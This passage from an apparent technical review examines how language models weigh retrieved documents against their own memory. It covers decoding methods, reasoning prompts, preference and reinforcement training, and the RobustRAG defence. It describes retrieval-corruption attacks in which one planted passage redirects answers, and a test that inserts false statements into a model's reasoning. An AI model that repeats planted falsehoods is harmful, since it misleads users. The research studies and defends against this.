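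### Context-aware decoding

Another group of methods works during decoding, the step in which a system turns the model's probabilities into words. In context-aware decoding, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Trusting Your Evidence*, the system computes the probability of each possible next word twice, with and without the text, and favours words that the text makes more likely. For a question $x$, a context $c$ and a candidate word $y$, the new probability is

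$$\tilde{p}(y) \;\propto\; p(y \mid c, x)\left(\frac{p(y \mid c, x)}{p(y \mid x)}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where every probability also depends on the words written so far. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives ordinary decoding, and a larger $\alpha$ gives the text more influence. Shi and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$ for conflicts between text and memory.

In their example, the question is how many World Cups Argentina has won. The document lists 1978, 1986 and 2022, but the LLaMA model still answered "Two", which was true until 2022. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "Two" a probability of 0.9 without the document and 0.6 with it, and "Three" a probability of 0.1 without it and 0.4 with it. With $\alpha = 1$, "Two" gets a weight of $0.6 \times 0.6/0.9 = 0.4$ and "Three" gets $0.4 \times 0.4/0.1 = 1.6$. The adjusted probability of "Three" is $1.6/(0.4 + 1.6) = 80\%$, so the system gives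 the right answer.

The numbers stay the same if "Chicago" replaces "Two", "Philadelphia" replaces "Three", and the document is the false one about Daley. Ordinary decoding would answer "Chicago", with a probability of 60%, but context-aware decoding answers "Philadelphia". The formula has no term for whether the text is true, so it amplifies a false claim as much as a correction.

NQ-Swap, the standard test for these methods, does not reveal this failure because it marks a model correct for repeating the false name in Longpre and colleagues' swapped-name passages. Under situated faithfulness, the same answer is an error. Context-aware decoding raised LLaMA-30B's score from 9.6% to 37.7%, which Shi and colleagues count as a success because they assume that the context is the more reliable source.

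The method can do harm even when the text is true. *CoCoA* (Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal, 2025) compared decoding methods using the documents that come with each test set. The table shows some of its results for Llama-3-8B. The average also includes two test sets not shown.

| Decoding | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA | NQ-Swap | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.6% | 85.7% | 80.5% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
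| Context-aware | 36.0% | 40.2% | 74.3% | 77.9% | 49.1% |
| AdaCAD | 45.5% | 82.5% | 81.3% | 62.3% | 62.5% |
| CoCoA | 49.3% | 90.4% | 93.8% | 79.2% | 71.7% |

Context-aware decoding more than halved accuracy on TriviaQA. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, suggests a likely reason: the formula divides by a word's probability without the text, so a word for which that probability is tiny can get a very large boost. Suppose the right word has a probability of 0.98 without the text and 0.99 with it, while a stray word goes from 0.00001 to 0.01. With $\alpha = 1$, the right word gets a weight of about 1 and the stray word gets 10. A system can avoid this by considering only words to which the model already assigns a reasonably high probability.

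Running the model twice for each word also roughly doubles the computing cost, as *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) notes.

### Adaptive decoding

Newer methods adjust the strength of the correction at every word. AdaCAD, from 2025, replaces the fixed $\alpha$ with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's predictions with and without the text. This divergence is zero when the predictions are identical and grows as they differ more, so the correction is small when memory and text agree. This removes most of the damage on TriviaQA.

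CoCoA uses more signals: how far the text shifts the prediction, how much uncertainty the text removes, and how far the most likely word with the text is ahead of the runner-up. Khandelwal and colleagues intend CoCoA to give the text more weight when it conflicts with memory and the model is sure what the text says, but in their published formula a higher conflict score lowers that weight. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) first predicts whether text and memory conflict. It decodes normally if it predicts no conflict, and otherwise steers the answer towards the text.

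These methods detect conflicts better, but they still resolve them in favour of the text. CoCoA's score of 79.2% on NQ-Swap means that Llama-3-8B repeated the planted false name about four times in five, compared with less than half the time under ordinary decoding.

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, put the whole family into one formula:

$$q_\tau(y) \;\propto\; p(y \mid x)^{1-\tau}\, p(y \mid c, x)^{\tau}.$$

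At $\tau = 0$ the model answers from memory, and at $\tau = 1$ it uses the text in the ordinary way. Values in between blend the two. Above 1, the formula increases the text's influence beyond the ordinary level and penalises words that memory makes likely. Context-aware decoding has $\tau = 1 + \alpha$, so it always lies above 1, and Jiang and colleagues place AdaCAD and CoCoA there too. No fixed value suits every case, because only lowering $\tau$ below 1 can restore a correct answer from memory that false text has displaced, while a higher $\tau$ helps when the text is true but the model still answers from memory.

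Their own method, Adaptive Regime Routing, therefore changes $\tau$ at each word. It compares the probability of the most likely next word with and without the text. If this probability is higher with the text, the method raises $\tau$ above 1, and otherwise it lowers $\tau$ below 1. The size of the adjustment depends on how much the two predictions differ.

To test the new method, Jiang and colleagues asked each model about every fact in three wordings, and used only facts that the model got right every time or wrong every time. When the text was false and the model knew the fact, earlier decoding methods gave an exactly correct answer less than 6% of the time. The new method raised this to between 16% and 33% across four model families, and they report no loss when the text was true.

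That is progress for decoding, but the models still lost at least two-thirds of the answers they could give from memory. Exact matching is strict, so a few of these may be correct answers in a different form. Part of the reason is probably that the test for raising or lowering $\tau$ treats a concentrated prediction as a sign that the text is right. A clearly worded false statement can concentrate the prediction as much as a true one, which is also why context confidence discriminated so poorly in the tests by Huang and colleagues.

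## Letting the model reason about which source to trust, and training it to

A confidence rule reduces each answer to a number and leaves out the reasons for believing it. If a document places Daley in Philadelphia, the model's best reason to reject it is another fact in its memory, his 21 years in Chicago. Huang and colleagues therefore also had models reason about whether to trust the document or their own memory, an approach they call *self-guided confidence reasoning*.

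### Two ways of asking

The implicit version uses a single prompt, which warns the model that the document may not be trustworthy and asks for the best answer based on its own knowledge and its judgement of the document. The question comes before the document, and the model writes only its answer. This is the same warning prompt that, by the earlier estimate, does more good than harm for GPT-4o mini once about 4.5% of contexts are false. Its three worked examples are taken from plain prompting and all contain a correct document, so if anything they encourage the model to follow the text.

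The explicit version takes three requests. The model first answers from memory and then, separately, from the document. A final prompt shows it the question, the document and both answers, and asks it to write out three steps:

1. It explains which known facts led to its internal answer and how confident it is.
2. It checks the document against those facts and looks for contradictions or other signs that the document is unreliable.
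3. It decides which of the two answers is more likely to be right and puts that answer alone on the last line.

This prompt also has three worked examples. In two, the model rejects a false document by recalling specific facts, such as the location of the French parliament. In the third, the model's internal answer is that Paul Caillaud was a football player, but it notes that it can't name a team he played for and accepts the document, which describes a French pharmacist and politician.

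The table compares both versions with plain prompting and the best confidence rule. All figures are averages over the six test sets.

| Method | GPT-4o mini: true contexts | False contexts | SF | Llama-3-8B: true contexts | False contexts | SF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 93.3% | 10.1% | 51.7% | 91.8% | 10.2% | 51.0% |
| Threshold on internal confidence | 81.4% | 52.5% | 66.9% | 74.1% | 43.3% | 58.7% |
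| Implicit reasoning | 91.6% | 46.2% | 68.9% | 86.4% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| Explicit reasoning | 87.1% | 51.9% | 69.5% | 79.5% | 27.5% | 53.5% |

With explicit reasoning, GPT-4o mini resisted false text about as well as with the confidence rule, but it lost six points of accuracy with true text instead of twelve. This is an improvement in judgement. The two kinds of reasoning beat the better fixed policy for each test set by five or six points, compared with three for the confidence rule. GPT-4o gained up to 24.2 points over plain prompting, which puts its SF at about 78%, almost four points above its best confidence rule.

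GPT-4o mini has a slightly higher SF with explicit reasoning, but SF is calculated as if half the contexts were false. If only 5% were false, overall accuracy based on the averages above would be 89.4% with implicit reasoning, 89.2% with plain prompting and 85.3% with explicit reasoning. Explicit reasoning overtakes implicit reasoning only when more than about 44% of contexts are false. Implicit reasoning also needs one short request instead of three. Huang and colleagues recommend it where saving computation matters, and explicit reasoning where users need to see reasons.

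### Right facts, wrong conclusion

Llama-3-8B did worse with either kind of reasoning than with the confidence rule. It also scored lower overall when it wrote out its reasons than when it was given only the warning, because it gained 2.5 points when the text was false but lost seven when the text was true.

Llama-3-8B had the knowledge to do better with explicit reasoning. On TriviaQA with false contexts, it answered 64.6% of questions correctly under the confidence rule but only 34.0% with explicit reasoning. In the Daley example, it produced the right years in Chicago from memory but still followed the document about Philadelphia.

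The model's argument closely resembles the worked example about Caillaud. In both, the model notes a gap in its memory and accepts a detailed document. This makes sense for Caillaud, because the model has no facts behind its own answer, but for Daley it has exactly the facts the question asks about. Llama-3-8B may have copied the form of the example without the condition that makes it valid. Huang and colleagues attribute the failure more generally to the model's weak reasoning.

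### Training on a sound and an unsound argument

To teach the small model to reason better, Huang and colleagues developed Confidence Reasoning Direct Preference Optimization (CR-DPO), which trains the model on arguments it has written itself.

1. The researchers choose a case in which exactly one source is right, either a wrong internal answer with a true document or a right internal answer with a false one.
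2. They tell the model which source is right and ask it to explain why. This gives the preferred argument.
3. They then lie to the model about which source is right and ask it to explain again. This gives the rejected argument.
4. They repeat the process with different prompts and examples to get a second pair of arguments for the same case.
5. They train the model to favour the preferred argument over the rejected one.

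In the Daley case, the preferred argument would defend Chicago and the rejected one would defend Philadelphia. The last step uses direct preference optimization, an existing method that compares the model in training with a frozen copy of itself. Let $x$ be the prompt, $r^+$ the preferred argument and $r^-$ the rejected one. Training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(r^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(r^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(r^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(r^- \mid x)}\right),$$

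where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the probability under the frozen copy, and $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The expression shrinks as the preferred argument becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. The constant $\beta$, here 0.1, sets how strongly the comparison counts. Huang and colleagues added a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred argument.

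The training data had 17,895 cases from four of the six collections. The researchers sampled one preferred argument per case, and an automatic check found that all but 375 ended in the right answer. The table shows Llama-3-8B's SF before and after training.

| Test set | In the training mix? | Plain prompting | Explicit reasoning | After CR-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedditQA | Yes | 49.8% | 65.1% | 79.6% |
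| TriviaQA | Yes | 54.0% | 60.4% | 73.2% |
| PopQA | Yes | 56.3% | 58.2% | 66.0% |
| Natural Questions | Yes | 49.7% | 49.7% | 56.2% |
| FreshQA | No | 47.0% | 42.5% | 49.7% |
| ClashEval | No | 49.4% | 45.2% | 49.8% |
| Average | | 51.0% | 53.5% | 62.4% |

After training, the model answered the Daley question correctly. It recalled the same years in Chicago but now used them as a reason to reject the document.

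Training raised SF over untrained explicit reasoning by an average of 10.4 points on the familiar collections and 5.9 on the two unfamiliar ones, FreshQA and ClashEval. But the trained model beat plain prompting by only 2.7 points on FreshQA and 0.4 on ClashEval. Untrained reasoning had lowered the scores on both sets, and training mostly recovered that loss.

The training also made the model more likely to reject true text. Its average accuracy with true contexts was 82.5%, against 91.8% under plain prompting, while its accuracy with false contexts rose from 10.2% to 42.3%. The trained model is therefore more accurate overall only if more than about 23% of contexts are false. The drop on true contexts may be partly due to the training cases, which paired a false document with every question the model had answered correctly from memory. The model therefore saw a far larger share of false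 documents than a well-kept collection would contain.

### Which parts of the training matter

Huang and colleagues tested the parts of CR-DPO on a simpler version with one pair of arguments per case, which averaged 61.5%.

- Training the model to prefer the right answer without any written reasoning lowered the average by 7.5 points. On FreshQA the score fell to 34.2%, below plain prompting and close to the model's closed-book accuracy of 32.7%.
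- Training only on the preferred arguments, as in ordinary supervised training, lowered the average by 5.5 points. Huang and colleagues think that the model then overfits to a single line of reasoning.
- Removing RedditQA from the training mix raised the scores on the other three familiar collections but lowered both unfamiliar ones by 2.5 points.
- Training on TriviaQA alone gave an average of 57.0% with the model's own arguments and 55.3% with arguments written by GPT-4o.

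The last result is surprising because developers often train small models on the output of stronger ones. Huang and colleagues explain that GPT-4o's arguments rely on facts that Llama-3-8B hasn't learned, so training it to imitate those arguments teaches it to assert things it can't recall. The explanation is plausible, but a difference of 1.7 points is small for test sets of 176 to 300 questions.

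Adding the second pair of arguments raised scores on familiar datasets and lowered them on unfamiliar ones. Huang and colleagues describe the loss as half a point, but their scores for the two unfamiliar datasets average 51.9% with one pair and 49.8% with two, a drop of 2.1 points. An operator whose documents differ from the training data might do better with one pair.

### Context-Driven Decomposition

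Newer models can follow a longer procedure without extra training. Chen and colleagues tested one in early 2026, called Context-Driven Decomposition (CDD), which has five steps:

1. State the answer that the context supports.
2. State the answer from memory.
3. Compare the two.
4. If they conflict, find the specific claim that causes the conflict and check it against established history or science.
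5. Resolve the conflict and give a final answer.

This resembles explicit reasoning, except that the model reads the context before stating its answer from memory, so false text may influence that answer too.

On the 2,250 questions with corrupted text, CDD raised Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy from 63.0% to 78.1%. Simply telling the model to override the context when it conflicts with established facts raised accuracy to 73.5%, about two-thirds of CDD's gain. The other steps in CDD helped mainly when the corruption affected one specific claim.

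| Type of corruption | Standard prompt | Simple warning | CDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One name swapped for another | 58.4% | 79.3% | 88.0% |
| Logical contradiction | 56.0% | 75.4% | 83.2% |
| Changed date or period | 68.8% | 70.0% | 71.3% |
| Distracting evidence | 68.8% | 69.2% | 69.9% |

Chen and colleagues also gave the model common misconceptions as its only context for 500 questions. It answered 15.0% correctly with the standard prompt and 62.0% with CDD.

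Longer output can't explain these gains. A five-step prompt of similar length, with empty steps such as restating the question, scored 40.1% on the corrupted text, though some of that drop may come from answers in the wrong format. Without the step that isolates the conflicting claim, the procedure scored 65.1%, little better than the standard prompt.

With clean text, however, CDD lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.2%. In an even mix of clean and corrupted text, this loss outweighed the gain on corrupted text. On these figures, CDD improves overall accuracy only if more than 54% of the texts are corrupted. It also did worse with clean text than with corrupted text, when good judgement should produce the opposite. CDD's steps may have led the model to find conflicts in passages that were accurate.

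One possible remedy is to use CDD only when a conflict is likely. Chen and colleagues had Gemini score how strongly each text contradicted its current answer, then sent the 30% of questions with the highest scores through all five steps. Accuracy on corrupted text was 68.5%, only one point higher than choosing 30% of the questions at random would give, so Gemini was evidently poor at identifying which questions required reasoning.

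Three Claude models, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, scored between 76.0% and 79.4% on the same corrupted texts without CDD, and CDD raised their scores by 2.2 to 4.6 points. Gemini wrote the corruptions, which may have made them more misleading to Gemini than to Claude.

### Whether the written reasons decide the answer

A user who reads that the model rejected a document because it contradicted known dates will naturally assume that this is why the answer came out as it did. Chen and colleagues tested that assumption by inserting a false statement into the model's reasoning, to the effect that no conflict existed and that it would trust the context completely. They then made the model give its final answer. They measured sensitivity as the relative fall in accuracy:

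$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before}}.$$

Gemini's accuracy with CDD fell from 78.1% to 28.0% after the insertion, a sensitivity of 64.1%. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the same insertion lowered its accuracy only from 63.7% to 61.1%. The three Claude models with CDD had sensitivities between about −3% and 7%, and two of them became slightly more accurate after the insertion. CDD had improved Claude's answers, but changing the written reasoning had almost no effect on them.

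Chen and colleagues point out a flaw in this test. The inserted sentence contains both a false claim and a resolution to trust the context, so Gemini may have been obeying an instruction rather than reasoning from a premise. They also cut the reasoning off after the second step, and Gemini's accuracy fell to 32.6%, below its closed-book accuracy of 44.7%. The cut therefore probably disrupted the format of the answer as well as removing reasons.

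Claude's low sensitivity also has more than one possible explanation. The written steps may only justify an answer the model reached before or independently of them. Or the model may have recognised the inserted sentence as a mistake and corrected for it, which would be a strength. Gemini's sensitivity suggests that its reasoning affects its answers, but also means that one bad sentence can undo the benefit of that reasoning.

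In either case, a convincing explanation is weak evidence of how a model chose between its sources. It can still be useful, because a user can check the facts in it. If a model rejects Philadelphia and cites Daley's years in Chicago, the user can look up those years, whether or not they led the model to its answer.

### A small gate that triggers a warning

In *Towards Context-Robust LLMs*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) train the model to report any contradiction between its memory and the text and to give both answers, rather than argue for one source. Their method, gated representation fine-tuning, leaves the original parameters unchanged and adds a small component that modifies the model's internal signals at one layer.

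If $h$ is the list of numbers that represents the input at that layer, the component replaces it with

$$h + g(h)\, R^\top (Wh + b - Rh), \qquad g(h) = \sigma(w_g h + b_g).$$

The second term is a learned adjustment. The matrices $R$ and $W$ have only four rows each, which limits the adjustment to a few directions. The gate $g(h)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much of the adjustment to apply. The model behaves as before when the gate is near 0 and switches to the behaviour it learned in training as the gate approaches 1.

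The training examples cover four cases:

| What the model knows | Context | Desired response | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know the answer | Contains the right answer | Answer from the context | 0 |
| Knows the answer | Agrees | Give the shared answer | 0 |
| Knows the answer | Contradicts it | Report the contradiction and give both answers | 1 |
| Knows the answer | Unhelpful | Say so and answer from memory | 1 |

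In one example, the model is asked what Sacramento is the capital of and given a text in which the answer is Harding County. The model is meant to point out the contradiction, answer California from memory, and add that the context supports Harding County. The user can then decide between them, since they may want the newer answer or may be guarding against misinformation.

Zeng and colleagues used only 200 questions for training. Llama-2-7B-Chat had answered 100 of them correctly in all three attempts and failed the other 100 in all three. The component they added is about 0.0004% of the size of the model. They report better performance with misleading and unhelpful contexts and no loss with helpful ones.

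In the four training cases, however, the context is always right when the model doesn't know the answer. The examples therefore don't prepare the model for a false text about something it doesn't know, and the gate will probably stay shut and let it repeat the text. The SF measure also doesn't suit responses that give two answers, since lenient marking would count them as correct even though the model hasn't chosen between them.

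### Rewarding a correct memory when the text is false

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, can directly teach it which source to trust. A common form called GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and makes the model more likely to give the ones that score above average. GRPO works badly when the text is false, because the model may repeat the false claim in every attempt. All the answers are then equally wrong, so none scores above average and the model learns nothing from them.

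*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* addresses this with a method called Knowledgeable-R1. Training has three objectives:

- With only the question, the model should answer correctly from memory.
- With the question and the text, it should answer correctly, using the text where that helps.
- With the question and the text, it should also become more likely to give the answers it wrote without the text, if those answers are right.

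For the last objective, the method takes answers that the model wrote from memory and computes how probable they would be with the text in view. It then compares them with the answers that the model wrote using the text. An answer with reward $R$ gets the advantage

$$A = \frac{R - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}},$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover both groups together. Training raises the probability of answers with positive advantages and lowers that of the others.

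Suppose the model answers "Philadelphia" in all four attempts when it reads the false document about Daley, but answers "Chicago" in three of four attempts without the document. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The four answers based on the document all earn 0, so comparing them with each other provides no training signal. In the combined group of eight, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so "Chicago" gets an advantage of about 1.3 and "Philadelphia" about −0.8. Training on these advantages pushes the model toward answering "Chicago" with the document in view.

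The supplied text is usually helpful, so answers from memory often lose this comparison, and training could eliminate them. Knowledgeable-R1 therefore multiplies their negative advantages by a factor $\beta$, which varies between 0.01 and 1 during training. (CR-DPO's $\beta$ is a different quantity.) On the main dataset, Knowledgeable-R1's $\beta$ fell to 0.01 within eight steps, so the model received almost no penalty for wrong answers from memory.

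The tests used ConFiQA, a benchmark with true and counterfactual contexts. The figures are averages over its three kinds of question.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B: true contexts | False contexts | Llama-3.1-8B: true contexts | False contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 28.0% | 28.0% | 31.8% | 32.5% |
| Standard RAG prompt | 68.8% | 10.9% | 67.8% | 21.4% |
| Supervised training | 74.8% | 22.6% | 75.3% | 38.0% |
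| GRPO | 78.3% | 24.2% | 80.1% | 38.8% |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 77.2% | 36.9% | 78.0% | 47.0% |

Knowledgeable-R1 clearly beats the standard prompt in both conditions. According to the abstract, performance doesn't degrade when the context is fully accurate, but the method scored one or two points below GRPO there. Giving more weight to the second objective reportedly closes the gap and keeps most of the resistance to false text. The method also beat GRPO on false contexts when 99% of the training contexts were correct, which suggests it doesn't depend on an unrealistically high share of false documents in training.

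With false contexts, both models scored higher after this training than they had originally scored without any context, which better judgement alone can't explain. Qwen2.5-7B originally knew the answers to about a quarter of the questions with multiple conflicts. When given false text, it answered 79.6% of that quarter correctly after Knowledgeable-R1, compared with 46.5% after GRPO, so it resisted the text much better. But it also answered 22.6% of the other questions correctly, compared with 10.4% after GRPO, although it hadn't originally known those answers and the text didn't contain them.

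Those remaining questions account for about half of Knowledgeable-R1's lead over GRPO on this part of the benchmark. Rewarding right answers may have taught the model new facts, or which answers tend to be marked correct on the benchmark. Knowledgeable-R1's lead was also much smaller on simple one-step questions that Qwen2.5-7B could already answer, at 66.0% against GRPO's 62.5%.

### What reinforcement learning can and can't find

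Rewarding right answers might make a model more likely to keep its familiar answer, since that answer is often right, or more likely to change it. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) tested which happens in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, using small models in a text game rather than question answering. The game let them control exactly what the models had learned beforehand and calculate the best decision at every point.

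In the game, a key normally opens a locked chest four times out of five. Sometimes the lock has changed, in which case the key never works and a hammer does. A failed key could therefore mean bad luck or a changed lock. If a share $\nu$ of locks has changed, the probability of a changed lock after $k$ failures is

$$\pi(k) = \frac{\nu}{\nu + (1-\nu)\,0.2^k}.$$

With $\nu$ = 5%, this probability is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. Switching to the hammer is better once the probability passes about 44%, so a player should try the key twice and then switch.

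The researchers trained models from scratch on nine million games in which the player switched about as often as these probabilities suggest. The models learned to do the same, choosing the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. After reinforcement learning, they chose it 10% and 77% of the time, switching less often when it was premature and more often when it was right. For locks that changed 30% of the time, where switching is right after a single failure, the rate rose from 67% to 84%.

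This happened only if the models already switched often enough. When the right switch appeared in one in 23 decisions after two failures in the original games, the models learned it in nine out of ten training runs with small groups of attempts. When it appeared in at most one in 232 decisions, they learned it in none of 90 runs. Training then made the models less likely to switch, cutting the small probability they had given the hammer by a quarter to a half.

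What mattered was the number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. If an attempt at problem $i$ does this with probability $p_i$, and each group has $N$ attempts, the expected number over a training run is

$$\sum_i \left[1 - (1-p_i)^N\right].$$

A run had an even chance of learning to switch with about 35 such groups, and a 90% chance with about 80. More training could therefore make up for how rare the switch was. With four to eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that had appeared in one of 232 decisions. Dividing the same number of attempts into more, smaller groups also helped, because a second success in a group adds little.

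The game is much simpler than judging a document. All its rules share one form, so a model that learned to switch usually did so for every rule at once, whereas CR-DPO transferred only weakly to unfamiliar questions. The threshold of 35 groups also shifted with learning rate and model size, so that number probably won't carry over to question answering.

The underlying problem may well carry over, because a model that almost never rejects a false document gives ordinary reinforcement learning few successes to reward. Knowledgeable-R1 provides more successes by adding answers written without the text. CR-DPO obtains sound arguments by telling the model in advance which source is right. Before training, a developer could estimate how much such help is needed by sampling groups of answers with false documents and counting how many groups contain a correct answer.

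## What false text costs in deployed systems

Most methods that help a model reject false documents also make it reject some true ones. Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how often a system's documents are false. Let $p$ be the share of contexts that are true. The system's expected accuracy is

$$A(p) = p\,\text{Acc}_t + (1-p)\,\text{Acc}_f,$$

where $\text{Acc}_t$ and $\text{Acc}_f$ are its accuracies with true and with false contexts. The situated faithfulness score is the value of this expression at $p$ = 50%, and few operators would keep a document collection that bad.

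### When doubt pays

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on RedditQA, a set of questions paired with mistaken Reddit posts. With plain prompting, the model scored 96.0% with true contexts and 12.5% with false ones. With implicit reasoning, a single prompt that warns the model about the document, it scored 91.5% with true contexts and 79.0% with false ones. The table applies the formula to these figures.

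| Share of contexts that are true | Plain prompting | Implicit reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54.3% | 85.3% |
| 90% | 87.7% | 90.3% |
| 95% | 91.8% | 90.9% |
| 99% | 95.2% | 91.4% |

The warning raises the score by 31 points in the test, but lowers it by almost four points in a collection where 99% of the documents are true. The two prompts score the same when about 93.7% of contexts are true. By the earlier break-even formula, plain prompting is better when the share of true contexts $p > g/(g+h)$, where $g$ is the gain from doubting false contexts and $h$ is the loss from doubting true ones. The threshold varies a lot between question sets and methods, even for the same model.

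| Test set and method | Lost with true contexts | Gained with false contexts | Plain prompting is better above |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA, explicit reasoning | 13.6 points | 44.7 points | 77% true |
| RedditQA, implicit reasoning | 4.5 points | 66.5 points | 93.7% true |
| PopQA, implicit reasoning | 0.7 points | 37.3 points | 98% true |

The PopQA figure is uncertain because a loss of 0.7 points is only two questions out of 300. One question more or fewer would put the threshold anywhere from 97.4% to 99.1%. When a method loses almost no accuracy on true contexts, a test of this size can't locate the break-even point precisely.

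These thresholds also weight all errors equally. If repeating a falsehood is $R$ times as bad as failing to use a true document, the threshold becomes $Rg/(Rg+h)$. With $R$ = 5, which might suit a service that answers questions about drug doses, the warning on RedditQA does more good than harm until 98.7% of contexts are true. With $R$ = 1/5, that limit falls to about 75%. The lower value could suit an assistant that reads out a company's current leave policy, where replacing the policy with the model's own idea of a typical one does more damage than occasionally repeating a typo.

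### How often real text is wrong

Measured rates of bad text are hard to convert into $p$ because studies count different things. Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Astute RAG*, ran about 1,000 questions from four standard test sets through Google Search and kept ten passages for each. Roughly 70% of the passages did not directly contain the right answer. A passage can lack the answer because it is off topic, so this figure is not a rate of falsehood. When none of the ten passages contained the answer, the model's answers with and without the passages conflicted much less often than when one did, so irrelevance was probably more common than falsehood in those searches.

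Their count of conflicts is more useful. On 19.2% of the questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave different answers with and without the passages, and one of the two was right. The answer from memory was right in 47.4% of these cases, and the answer based on retrieval in the other 52.6%. So only the answer from memory was right on about 9% of all questions, and only the answer based on retrieval on about 10%. The even split in the tests of Huang and colleagues is therefore fairly close to what a system may face when memory and web search disagree, but very far from what it faces overall, because the choice between them made no difference on about four-fifths of the questions.

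These numbers also show how much good judgement could improve accuracy on ordinary searches. Claude scored 54.5% without retrieval and 55.5% with it, but would have scored about 64.6% if it had always chosen the better of the two answers. Retrieval raised accuracy on biomedical questions from 50.4% to 58.0%, and on PopQA, whose subjects are often obscure, from 29.8% to 36.0%. On TriviaQA, where the model answered most questions correctly without retrieval, it lowered accuracy from 82.0% to 76.7%.

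Outright falsehood seems to be rarer. In the counts given earlier from *DRAGged into Conflicts*, misinformation affected 1.1% of its queries and outdated information 13.5%, and the rates for ordinary searches may be lower. But the annotators looked for disagreement among an average of 9.2 search results per query and took the right answer from those same results, so they would have missed any mistake that every result repeated.

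On the RedditQA figures, plain prompting is clearly better when 1% of the supplied texts are false. At 14%, adding the warning would score more than five points higher, but only if the model resisted stale pages as well as it resisted mistaken Reddit posts. It probably wouldn't, because its memory of a changing fact may be as old as the page. Dates and a fresh index protect against stale text better than a warning does.

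Even rare false claims can cause many errors in a busy system. In *MedMisBench*, one false claim lowered average accuracy on medical exam questions by 33 points. If one question in a hundred came with such a claim, overall accuracy would fall by only a third of a point, which a routine quality check could easily miss. But a service that answered 10,000 questions a day would give about 33 more wrong answers daily.

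### Planted text, and questions beyond the model's memory

An average rate of false text is a poor guide when someone has planted the text. A person who wants a chatbot to repeat a falsehood chooses the question, and the share of false passages for that question can be high even if the collection as a whole is clean. Unreliable pages can have the same effect without anyone planning it. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) cites a case in which Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, suggested putting glue on pizza because of an unreliable web page.

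The model behind those summaries presumably had enough general knowledge to reject the glue. Suppose instead that someone asks who won last week's mayoral election in a small town, and the only page the model retrieves names the loser as the winner. The model finished training months ago, so it can't work out who won by reasoning about its own confidence. With only this page, the best it can do is abstain, or give the name and say that it comes from a single source.

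Xiang and colleagues tested something similar with RealtimeQA, a collection of questions about recent news. Without retrieval, Mistral-7B answered 8% of them correctly and Llama 2 7B answered 2%. By the earlier formula, choosing perfectly between memory and text could add at most four percentage points for Mistral and one for Llama over the better fixed policy.

With ten clean passages from Google Search, Mistral scored 69%. With one planted passage among the ten, accuracy fell to 16%, and the model gave the planted answer to 80% of the questions. On Natural Questions, where Mistral could answer 30% of the questions from memory, it gave the planted answer to 37%. Better memory may explain part of that difference, though the two question sets could also differ in how many of the clean passages contained the answer.

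### Answering from each passage separately

In each of these tests, the model also had nine clean passages, but on RealtimeQA it still followed the planted one most of the time. RobustRAG, a defence by Xiang and colleagues, stops one passage from influencing how the model reads the others.

1. The model answers the question ten times, each time with only one of the passages, and replies "I don't know" if the passage has no relevant information.
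2. The system discards the "I don't know" replies and extracts the keywords from the rest. It counts a keyword once per reply, however often the reply repeats it.
3. It keeps the keywords that appear in enough replies.
4. The model writes a final answer from the question and the surviving keywords, without seeing any passage.

With $n$ replies left after the second step, a keyword has to appear in at least $\min(0.2\,n,\ 3)$ of them. If eight pages cover the mayoral election, the threshold is 1.6, so the method drops a name that only one page supports. If only five pages cover it, the threshold is 1 and the method keeps that name. The method therefore protects well-covered questions better than obscure ones.

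Each passage can add at most one to any count, so the researchers can work out every set of keywords that could survive an attack and check whether the final answer would be right in all of them. This gives an accuracy that is guaranteed whatever one added passage contains. The table shows results on RealtimeQA, in percent. Both the attack and the guarantee assume one planted passage.

| | Clean passages | Under the tested attack | Guaranteed |
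|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ordinary RAG | 69 | 16 | None |
| Mistral-7B, RobustRAG | 71 | 72 | 38 |
| Llama 2 7B, ordinary RAG | 61 | 9 | None |
| Llama 2 7B, RobustRAG | 64 | 64 | 34 |

RobustRAG removed nearly all the damage from the attack without reducing performance on clean passages. Its guarantee covers far fewer questions because it must hold for the worst possible passage, not just a typical one. Each figure comes from 100 questions and small models that are now old, so differences of two or three points mean little, but the fall from 69% to 16% is much too large to be chance.

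Counting replies can fail when many pages have copied the same mistake. Xiang and colleagues accept that their defence can't work unless the useful passages outnumber the malicious ones, and the same limit applies to honest errors. A model that reads one passage at a time also can't combine facts from different pages. Grouping passages in twos or threes can ease this, and it removed a seven-point loss in another version of RobustRAG, but one bad passage then affects its whole group.

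The method takes eleven requests to the model instead of one, although ten of them are short. It also doesn't suit every model. Astute RAG tested the method on the paper's own questions, using real search results. With Claude, it scored 56.5%, one point above ordinary retrieval. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, it scored 45.6%, eight points below ordinary retrieval, because the model refused to answer so often.

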